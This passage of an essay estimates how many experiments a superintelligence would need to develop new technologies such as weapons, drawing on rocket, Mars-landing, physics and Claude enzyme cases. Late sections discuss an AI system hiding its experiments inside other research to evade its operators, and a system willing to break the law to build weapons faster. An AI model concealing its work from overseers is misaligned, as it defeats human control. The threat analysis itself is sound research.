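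Some rocket builders deliberately accept a high risk of failure. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes that companies that "fail fast" lose more early flights than those that try to remove every weakness before launch. Spectrum, a German rocket, flew for about 30 seconds on its first flight before its engines shut down and it fell into the sea. Its upper stage carried instruments to record vibration, and the company's chief executive called the flight a great success. The 45 per cent therefore includes flights that were partly experiments, so it understates what a careful designer could achieve.

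### Two thousand firings

Rocket builders fire new engines on the ground many times before launch. The F-1, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, needed an unusually large number of firings because of *combustion instability*. When the pressure rises slightly in one part of the chamber, the fuel there may burn faster and raise the pressure further. In the F-1, the resulting pressure waves swept around the chamber about 500 times a second and could wreck the engine within milliseconds.

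Oefelein and Yang (1993) collected the test records in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*. Between January 1959 and May 1960, engineers ran 44 full-scale tests of early injectors, the plates that spray fuel and oxygen into the chamber. In 20 of them, the engine became unstable by itself, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber.

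The outcome is hard to calculate because it depends on a small difference between two large effects. A wave's height changes over time *t* in proportion to

*e*^((*g* − *d*)*t*),

where *g* is the rate at which burning feeds the wave and *d* is the rate at which it loses energy. Suppose a designer calculates *g* as 95 per second and *d* as 100. The wave should shrink about 150-fold every second. If *g* is really 10 per cent higher, the wave grows 90-fold every second instead. The value of *g* depends on how jets break into droplets, how the droplets evaporate, and how the vapours mix and burn in turbulent gas, and no theory of the time could predict all that to within 10 per cent.

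In October 1962 NASA began Project First, an all-out effort to solve the problem. Over the next four years its engineers carried out about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests that the F-1 needed. They tried 14 injection patterns and 15 layouts of *baffles*, metal walls that divide the face of the injector into compartments. To check whether a design was stable, they set off a small bomb inside the running engine and timed how long the waves took to die away. According to NASA, 65 of the engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets from 1967 to 1973 without combustion instability.

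The engineers also ran cheaper experiments, including some in a thin, low-pressure chamber with transparent walls, which was useful for studying basic theories but couldn't reproduce what happened in the F-1. Even at the end, they did not fully understand their cure. The number of baffle compartments had no consistent effect on how quickly the waves died away, and the idea that baffles shelter small flames near the injector was still a conjecture. Oefelein and Yang wrote in 1993 that full-scale tests remained the largest and most reliable source of information for designing such engines.

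A superintelligence might have needed far fewer tests. Over 90 per cent of those in Project First were on one family of injectors with the same layout of baffles, and a better theory could have guided the changes. It could also have avoided much of the problem. According to NASA, an earlier engine with a curved injector had been stable, but by the time the team understood why, it was too late to change the F-1's shape. Soviet engineers instead fed several small chambers from one set of pumps, because small chambers are easier to keep stable.

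### The arithmetic of a hundred parts

Even if every part is individually reliable, a machine with many parts may not be. Suppose that a machine has 100 new parts, all of which must work, and that each has a 99 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the machine works with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Raising each part's chance of working to 99.9 per cent raises a 100-part machine's chance of working to 90 per cent. In a machine with 1,000 parts, each part would need a 99.99 per cent chance for the machine to reach the same 90 per cent.

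Cross and Vesely do this calculation for an imaginary new rocket with 17 main elements, such as engines and separation systems. Elements of each kind have failed on between 0.2 and 2 per cent of early flights, which gives the whole rocket a 13 per cent chance of failing on its first flight. If some of the elements have already flown on other rockets, the chance drops to 9 per cent.

Failures are independent when the failure of one part doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Real failures often share a cause, such as a bad batch of metal or a wrong equation. When every part has to work, shared causes can help. If all 100 parts would fail together or not at all, the machine would have a 99 per cent chance of working rather than 37. But shared causes make *redundancy* (fitting a spare that can take over) less effective.

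With a spare for each of the 100 parts, a pair fails only if both of its members do. If failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.01², or one in 10,000, and the whole machine works 99 per cent of the time. But if a tenth of each part's failures have a cause that also disables the spare, the chance that a pair fails rises to about one in 900, and the machine's chance of working falls to about 90 per cent.

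The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two identical navigation computers in case one failed. Both ran software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for that software to store. Both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. The inquiry found that a simulation on the ground, using the real navigation unit and the new flight path, would have exposed the fault. A more careful designer could therefore have found it without a full-scale test.

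Designers can also add a *safety margin*, making each part stronger than it needs to be. Suppose a part has to carry a load of 100 units, and that errors in the designer's estimate of its strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A part designed for 123 units then has a 1 per cent chance of being too weak. At 131 units the chance is 0.1 per cent. If a machine has 100 such parts, adding only those 8 units to each raises its chance of working from 37 to 90 per cent.

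But the designer has to know how large the errors are. If the standard deviation is really 20 units, a part designed for 131 has a 6 per cent chance of being too weak, and the chance that all 100 parts hold is about one in 500. Like the designers of the Castle bombs, an inventor working with a new kind of part has little experience to help estimate the size of the errors.

Margins also add weight. Aviation rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load it should ever meet, while rockets are often built to only 1.25 to 1.4 times because every extra kilogram of structure displaces cargo. This is one reason new rockets fail more often than new bridges. But even a thin margin can be enough to survive an unexpected load. On the Space Shuttle's first flight, in 1981 with two astronauts aboard, the pressure wave from its boosters was much stronger than predicted. The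 shuttle survived, and engineers reduced the wave before the next flight.

### A landing that nobody could rehearse

NASA's Curiosity rover weighed almost a tonne, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers, so its designers came up with the *sky crane*. A parachute and retrorockets slowed the craft, then a stage with its own engines hovered and lowered the rover on nylon tethers (NASA, 2013). Once the wheels touched the ground, the stage cut the tethers and flew off to crash about 400 metres away. *Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* calls the system "novel and untested". It worked on its first use, in August 2012.

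Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the air is about a hundred times denser and gravity is more than twice as strong. They relied heavily on simulation to combine the stages but tested the pieces extensively. In Mobility Engineering's *The Mars Science Laboratory Touchdown Test Facility* (2009), a full-scale rover hangs from an overhead winch to reproduce the touchdown. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Landing System Drop Test* (2011) shows a later trial, in which the laboratory that built Curiosity lowered a test rover through the full motion of the final descent. Other teams opened the parachute in a giant wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet.

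At least one of these tests changed the design. In 2007 samples of the planned heat-shield material failed in a jet of hot gas, and the team switched to a different one. Without that test, Curiosity might have burned up, even with a working sky crane. The landing is therefore a first-attempt success by the looser standard, like the untested uranium bomb of 1945, and does not support skipping experiments altogether.

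The team could do without a full-scale test because the landing happened in stages. The parachute only had to bring the craft within a certain range of heights and speeds before the engines took over, and the designers could make the engines cope with a wider range than they expected. The craft also measured its height and speed as it fell and corrected its course, so errors did not build up. According to *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program*, the difficulty of testing the whole system influenced the choice of design.

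Splitting a machine into stages doesn't protect it if the stages affect each other in ways nobody has noticed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers had seen the false signal when they tested the legs. They had also tested the combined system, but with the sensors wired wrongly, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

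One landing is also a small sample. Two-thirds of earlier Mars landers had crashed or lost contact, according to Scientific American's *Sky Crane*. In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed safely with nearly the same system. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, two successes in a row would happen one time in nine. The two landings therefore suggest that the sky crane was better than its predecessors, but they do not show how reliable it is.

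### Designing around ignorance

The sky crane's designers chose a machine that they could trust without a full test. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, based exploratory engineering on a similar choice. He picks designs whose behaviour depends little on what the designer doesn't know. If nobody can calculate the friction in a bearing exactly, for example, the engineer finds an upper limit and designs a machine that would still work at that limit. The result may be slow, heavy and wasteful, but that doesn't matter if the aim is only to show that such a machine could work.

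Tsiolkovsky's argument of 1903 fits this principle well. In empty space and away from gravity, a rocket that starts from rest reaches a speed of

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket has to be about 13 times as heavy as the empty one. For gunpowder, with an exhaust speed of around 1 kilometre a second, the ratio is about 73,000.

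Tsiolkovsky didn't need accurate figures. If the exhaust from hydrogen and oxygen were 10 per cent slower, the ratio would rise from 13 to 17, which is harder but still conceivable. Even if gunpowder exhaust were twice as fast, the ratio would still be about 270.

Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years ahead of the engineers in proposing that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television signals around nearly the whole world. A satellite stays above the same place if it circles once a day, and its distance *r* from the centre of the Earth is then

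*r* = (*GMT*²/4π²)^(1/3),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *T* is the length of a day. The satellite has to be about 35,800 kilometres above the ground. Because of the cube root, an error of 1 per cent in the Earth's mass would move the orbit by only a third of a per cent.

Epoch deliberately picked successes, but it argues that exploratory engineers have an easier task than most forecasters because they only have to describe a plausible route to a technology, not predict when someone will build it.

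They are less reliable about what is impossible. Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, but chemists later made solid fuels with much faster exhaust. Two of the rockets in Seradata's list, Epsilon and Long March 11, burn such fuels and reached orbit on their first flights. An engineer can show that something is possible with one working design, but ruling it out requires considering every alternative, including materials that nobody has invented.

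A superintelligence could use Drexler's principle to choose which weapons to attempt, but it only covers gaps in knowledge that the designer has recognised. Following the principle also reduces performance, and a rocket or a compact warhead may not work unless it performs nearly as well as its materials allow. Nobody has yet built the molecular machines Drexler described in *Nanosystems* (1992), so his most ambitious use of the principle is untested.

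Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also left most of the design undone. Tsiolkovsky's equation includes the exhaust speed but doesn't cover how to keep the flame steady, which took Project First 2,000 firings to work out for one engine. Clarke's 1945 article got the orbit right, but it described relay stations with live-in crews, supplied and relieved by regular rocket flights. The satellites that engineers put in that orbit in the 1960s were small and uncrewed.

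## How many experiments a superintelligence would still need

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that a superintelligence could do without experiments. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a civilisation full of copies of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann, thinking 10,000 times faster than we do. They say it would spend much of its time waiting for results, but would notice this and work to shorten the wait. Much of their disagreement with the sceptics is therefore about how many experiments a superintelligence would still need and how long they would take.

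In their shopping example, a car ten times faster than the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster, and no car could make it more than 3 times faster. But suppose the shopper also cuts the time in the shop by a factor *r*. If travel takes up a share *p* of the trip and becomes *s* times faster, the whole trip speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*).

The table applies this to a research project in which thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and experiments take up various shares of the original time.

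| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments take as long as before | A tenth as long | A hundredth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times faster | 92 | 526 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 182 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |

If half of a ten-year project is spent on experiments, and a superintelligence reduced the thinking time to almost nothing, the project would still take about five years. If the experiments also took a tenth as long, it would take about six months. The project's length would then depend almost entirely on how much a superintelligence could shorten the experiments, which nobody has been able to measure for anything smarter than a human.

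### Ways to test less

Sometimes an earlier experiment has already produced the answer. In 1785 Henry Cavendish removed the oxygen and nitrogen from a sample of air and found that a tiny bubble, at most 1/120 of the nitrogen's volume, would not react with anything. More than a century later Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay realised that the bubble had been argon, a previously unknown gas. A better reader of Cavendish's results might have suspected a new gas much earlier, although a small leftover bubble could have many more ordinary explanations. Rayleigh and Ramsay had a new measurement to guide them, which showed that nitrogen from air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals.

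Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the errors have a common cause, repeating the test helps very little. For example, if a drug works in mice but not in people, running 25 experiments on mice won't reveal that it fails in people.

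Another suggestion is to run many tests at once and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples carries an infection. A laboratory can give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools of blood. The first pool contains some of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second some of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The infected sample's number has a 1 in each position whose pool tests positive and a 0 in the rest, so ten simultaneous tests can replace 1,000 separate ones.

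No scheme could manage with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. This kind of minimum is rarely a serious obstacle, since a modern instrument returns millions of bits rather than a yes or no. A more important weakness of the pooling scheme is that it assumes exactly one infected sample. If two are infected, the results can point to a third sample that is healthy. An experimenter who combines tests therefore has to know roughly what kinds of answer are possible.

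Finally, a builder can make a device that works whichever guess turns out to be right. Engineers did this with a prototype GPS satellite launched in 1977, which had a clock with a correction for Einstein's theory that they could switch on from the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the case slightly differently, saying that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that allowed for the theory and one that did not. The engineers first ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days and found that it gained time at within 1 per cent of the predicted rate. They had built for both outcomes, but they still used a measurement to choose the setting.

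Building for every outcome is easy when only one point is uncertain and a switch can settle it. Ten uncertain points with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations, and a machine that works with all of them will usually be heavier and less efficient.

### Einstein, the genome and a probe to Titan

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Einstein's theory of general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, and that the wait held up no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse of May 1919 provided that test. The eight years count from 1911, when he first proposed looking for the bending of starlight near the sun, but at that time he predicted only half the correct amount. A German expedition set out to photograph the eclipse of 1914, but the outbreak of war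 stopped it. If it had succeeded, the photographs would have contradicted his prediction.

Old data could also have corrected Einstein. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that his theory at the time accounted for 18 arcseconds a century of the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, when astronomers had measured about 43. Einstein kept the theory for another two years. A better reasoner might have dropped it at once, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The finished theory gave the right figure, which was persuasive because it had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit Mercury. Models of warheads, fusion capsules and rocket engines have many such numbers, so their agreement with old data is much less convincing.

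Their second example is the Human Genome Project, which, as they say, finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. They add that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. But the main surge in sequencing came in 1999 and 2000, around three years before the project ended, and about 8 per cent of the genome remained unread until 2022. The example is good evidence that people can make measurements much faster once they concentrate on the bottleneck, but poor evidence that they can make fewer, because the project sped up by reading more DNA and read each stretch several times.

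Space probes are the best of the three, since launching one is so expensive that engineers have to think hard beforehand. The European probe Huygens is a fair test of how well that works. It left for Saturn's moon Titan in 1997 aboard the Cassini spacecraft, without a full trial of the radio link. In 2000 an engineer had a ground station imitate the probe's signal and discovered that Cassini's receiver could not cope with the change in frequency caused by the two craft's relative motion. Most of the data from Titan would have been lost. Nobody could replace the receiver, so the mission's planners changed Cassini's path to reduce the relative speed, and Huygens landed successfully in 2005. The planners reasoned their way to a solution, but only after a cheap test had revealed the mistake. A more careful designer would not have needed the test, because the physics of the shift had been in textbooks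 since the nineteenth century.

### Calendar time

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than ours, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models also have to be checked against the real thing, and those checks can go no faster than the real thing does.

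Engineers can speed up some physical tests with heat. By a common rule of thumb, a chemical reaction goes about twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a plastic kept at 70 °C for a year should age about as much as it would in 32 years at 20 °C. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of faster test in mind. It works if the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures, which engineers would also have to check.

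Kelly also picked some of the slowest experiments there are. An engine test or an explosion takes minutes at most, and nearly all the calendar time goes into preparing for it. The engineers who fixed the F-1 rocket engine's instability ran about 2,000 full-scale tests in four years, or between one and two a day. At that rate, a superintelligence that needed a tenth as many would have finished in about five months. Kelly's argument rules out an invention on the first day, as he intended, but gives little reason to doubt one within the first year.

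In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, as economists do for extra workers or machines. He lists five limits on what it can add: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks most of these limits loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to build better instruments or find faster kinds of experiment.

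He guesses that major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one discovery a year, usually a new technique, and that many of these discoveries could have been made much sooner. For example, scientists knew about the bacterial defence system CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

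His example is less clear than it looks, because researchers made progress during those 25 years. In 2005 they compared CRISPR sequences with DNA databases and found matches to viruses, which suggested that the system was a defence against them. Experiments on dairy bacteria confirmed this in 2007, and other experiments then identified the parts needed to cut DNA. A smarter community might have searched the databases as soon as they were large enough and started the experiments sooner, but it would still have had to do most of them.

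One of Amodei's limits, the need to protect patients and satisfy regulators, applies much less to weapons. It is part of why medical research is slow, and he assumes AI systems will respect it. A system willing to break the law would not be held back in the same way, so a forecast based on medicine may overestimate how long a weapon would take to develop.

### A billion years of thought

A LessWrong post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, argues that some experiments are unavoidable. Its example is molecular machines, but the reasoning applies more widely. A superintelligence could learn from much less data than we need, but it would still need some. Engineers can build a new circuit board that works the first time because others have already studied each component separately. When nobody has studied the components, the designer has to start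 by experimenting on them.

A commenter replied that humans depend on constant testing partly because we make so many mistakes. The commenter argued that a mind that rarely made mistakes could reason for much longer before needing a test. It could combine thousands of weak clues and check whether its ideas predicted results already published. This argument is good for tests that catch errors of reasoning, such as most of those that find faults in a computer chip's logic, but weaker for tests that supply a missing fact. Before 1944, for example, Los Alamos could not have worked out how often its reactor plutonium would split spontaneously, however carefully it checked its reasoning.

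In another online debate, one participant described a team of 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, who think for a billion years. The team is allowed essentially no interesting experiments and a total of 10³⁰ computer operations, which would keep one of today's largest supercomputers busy for about 30,000 years. The participant gave the team perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working molecular nanotechnology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up science, puts the number of researchers in the world at about ten million, so the imaginary team would do as much thinking as all of them do in a million years.

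The opponent, who was trying to build such technology, answered with a puzzle. Someone is holding up a number of fingers behind their back, and the team has a billion years to decide on its one guess. Thinking is useless here because nothing the team can observe depends on the number of fingers. The published record is different, since it contains a great deal about how atoms behave. (The team could also spend the time designing something that works for any number of fingers.)

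The first participant added that the same team, given every book from 1900 and a huge amount of video from the time, could probably have invented nearly everything we have now, including aircraft and rockets. This is believable for aircraft, because people in 1900 could already study air, wood and petrol engines. It is less believable for nuclear weapons, because physicists had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier and had not yet detected the atomic nucleus or the neutron. The team could have imagined a chain reaction, but it would have had no evidence that uranium could sustain one.

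The participant offered the 40 per cent figure as a guess. It is most useful for showing how far apart the two sides are, since the opponent put the chance at practically nothing.

### Can anyone simulate from the literature?

The same critics doubt that the published record is good enough to work from. One complained that scattered papers by different scientists, with different equipment and technicians, do not contain enough usable information for even a superintelligence to skip the research. Some results are wrong, and a few are fraudulent. A designer who chooses which papers to believe can build many models that each fit part of the literature, with no way to tell which is right.

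Researchers who planned to repeat 193 experiments from leading cancer biology papers reported in 2021 that none of the papers described its methods fully enough for them to do so without asking the original scientists. Physics and chemistry papers may describe their methods better, but important details also go unrecorded outside biology, as the makers of Fogbank found.

Many unreliable papers can together give a reliable answer. If 100 laboratories measure the same quantity, each with an independent error of about 20 per cent, the error of the average is about 2 per cent. But if they all use a method that reads 10 per cent too high, the average will be 10 per cent too high, however many papers there are. A superintelligence could catch some shared errors by comparing quantities that physical laws connect. It might also notice that one laboratory's figures never agree with anyone else's.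 It would have very little to compare for a material that only two groups have made.

Repeating a doubtful measurement would often be the fastest way to settle it. A superintelligence that read the literature well could identify the, say, twenty results on which a design depends and have only those checked, instead of repeating years of research. Poor records are therefore a strong reason to expect that it would need some experiments, but they do little to show that it would need as many as humans would.

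### The enzyme in the database

A recent announcement shows how the work is divided today. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of public DNA databases by the company's AI model. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, searching more than 200,000 genes for a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, picking out about 3,500 candidates and narrowing these to 20. One copy found that a known enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria sat beside a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, much as in CRISPR.

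Anthropic estimates that the search in which Claude spotted a new enzyme system would have taken an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the DNA repeats are copied into a set of short RNA molecules, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

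Credit for the discovery is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a University of Copenhagen scientist's claim that his group had studied the system for four years and had told Claude about its results, which match what Anthropic announced. Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. If the Copenhagen scientist is right, part of what looked like 21 hours of thought may have been his group's research. Even if Anthropic is right, the search relied on DNA that laboratories around the world had spent decades sequencing. Either way, finding out what the enzyme does will take more experiments.

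Anthropic's work on proteins allows a rough count of the tests saved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports the company's claim that 22 to 35 per cent of Claude's designs attached to their intended target, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Outside firms did the testing. If each design has an independent chance *q* of working, the number a researcher must test for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

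*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*).

At the typical rates this comes to between 19 and 29 designs, and at Claude's rates to between 7 and 13. The better designs therefore cut the number of tests by something like half or two-thirds. (The failures were not really independent, since Claude had no success at all with one of its 15 targets.)

Testing fewer designs does not shorten the wait proportionally, because a laboratory can test all the designs in one batch. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that laboratory testing still takes weeks. A superintelligence that raised the success rate to 90 per cent would need to test only two designs, but it would wait about as long for the result. It could avoid this wait only if it trusted a design enough to use it untested.

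### Who would notice the tests

LessWrong's nanobot post argues that an AI system could not get the missing facts by hiding its experiments inside other research, at least in the short run, because those facts are too specific for unrelated experiments to reveal. It concludes that the system's operators could quite possibly delay such a technology for years if they wanted to, with only minimal cooperation from the rest of the world. It says some developments would weaken this conclusion, especially automated factories and robots that could run a laboratory without human help.

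How easily a test can be detected depends mostly on its size. Other countries can detect a sizeable nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A measurement on a small sample looks like what thousands of laboratories do every day, and even someone who saw it might not know what it was for. The experiments that are hardest to replace by thought include many such small measurements, such as measuring an unknown property of a new material, so monitoring for tests could miss them.

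A programme leaves other traces. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and Soviet spies were inside it years before the first explosion. After noticing that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov warned Stalin in 1942 that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

But anyone who notices the experiments needs time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century that runs ten times faster. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project began. If a superintelligence needed fewer experiments, observers would have fewer signs to find and less time to act on them.

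### Estimating the time for one technology

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also makes a general forecast, that a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. It calculates that this would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort over the ten years, or ten thousandfold to allow for delays from experiments and equipment. It bases this forecast on the prediction that AI systems will exceed even the higher figure.

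The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it treats thought as always able to make up for missing experiments. In the formula at the start, it often can't. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up a fifth of a project's time, no amount of thinking can make the project more than five times faster. The paper replies that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while particle physics stood still. That is a sensible answer about the pace of a whole civilisation, but a particular weapon can't be finished before its slowest necessary part.

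Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that almost nobody makes estimates for particular technologies, and proposed a way to do it. The forecaster defines one technology precisely, states what the AI systems can do and what equipment they control, and estimates how long development would take. The forecaster does not need to model a superintelligence exactly, because if a billion AI systems no better than top human experts could develop something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

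Epoch could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and estimated that such an economy could double its energy supply within weeks. But factories have made solar panels for decades, so his estimate is mainly about how fast robots can build something familiar. For an unfamiliar device, the forecaster would also have to list the unmeasured properties and work out which measurements depend on the results of others.
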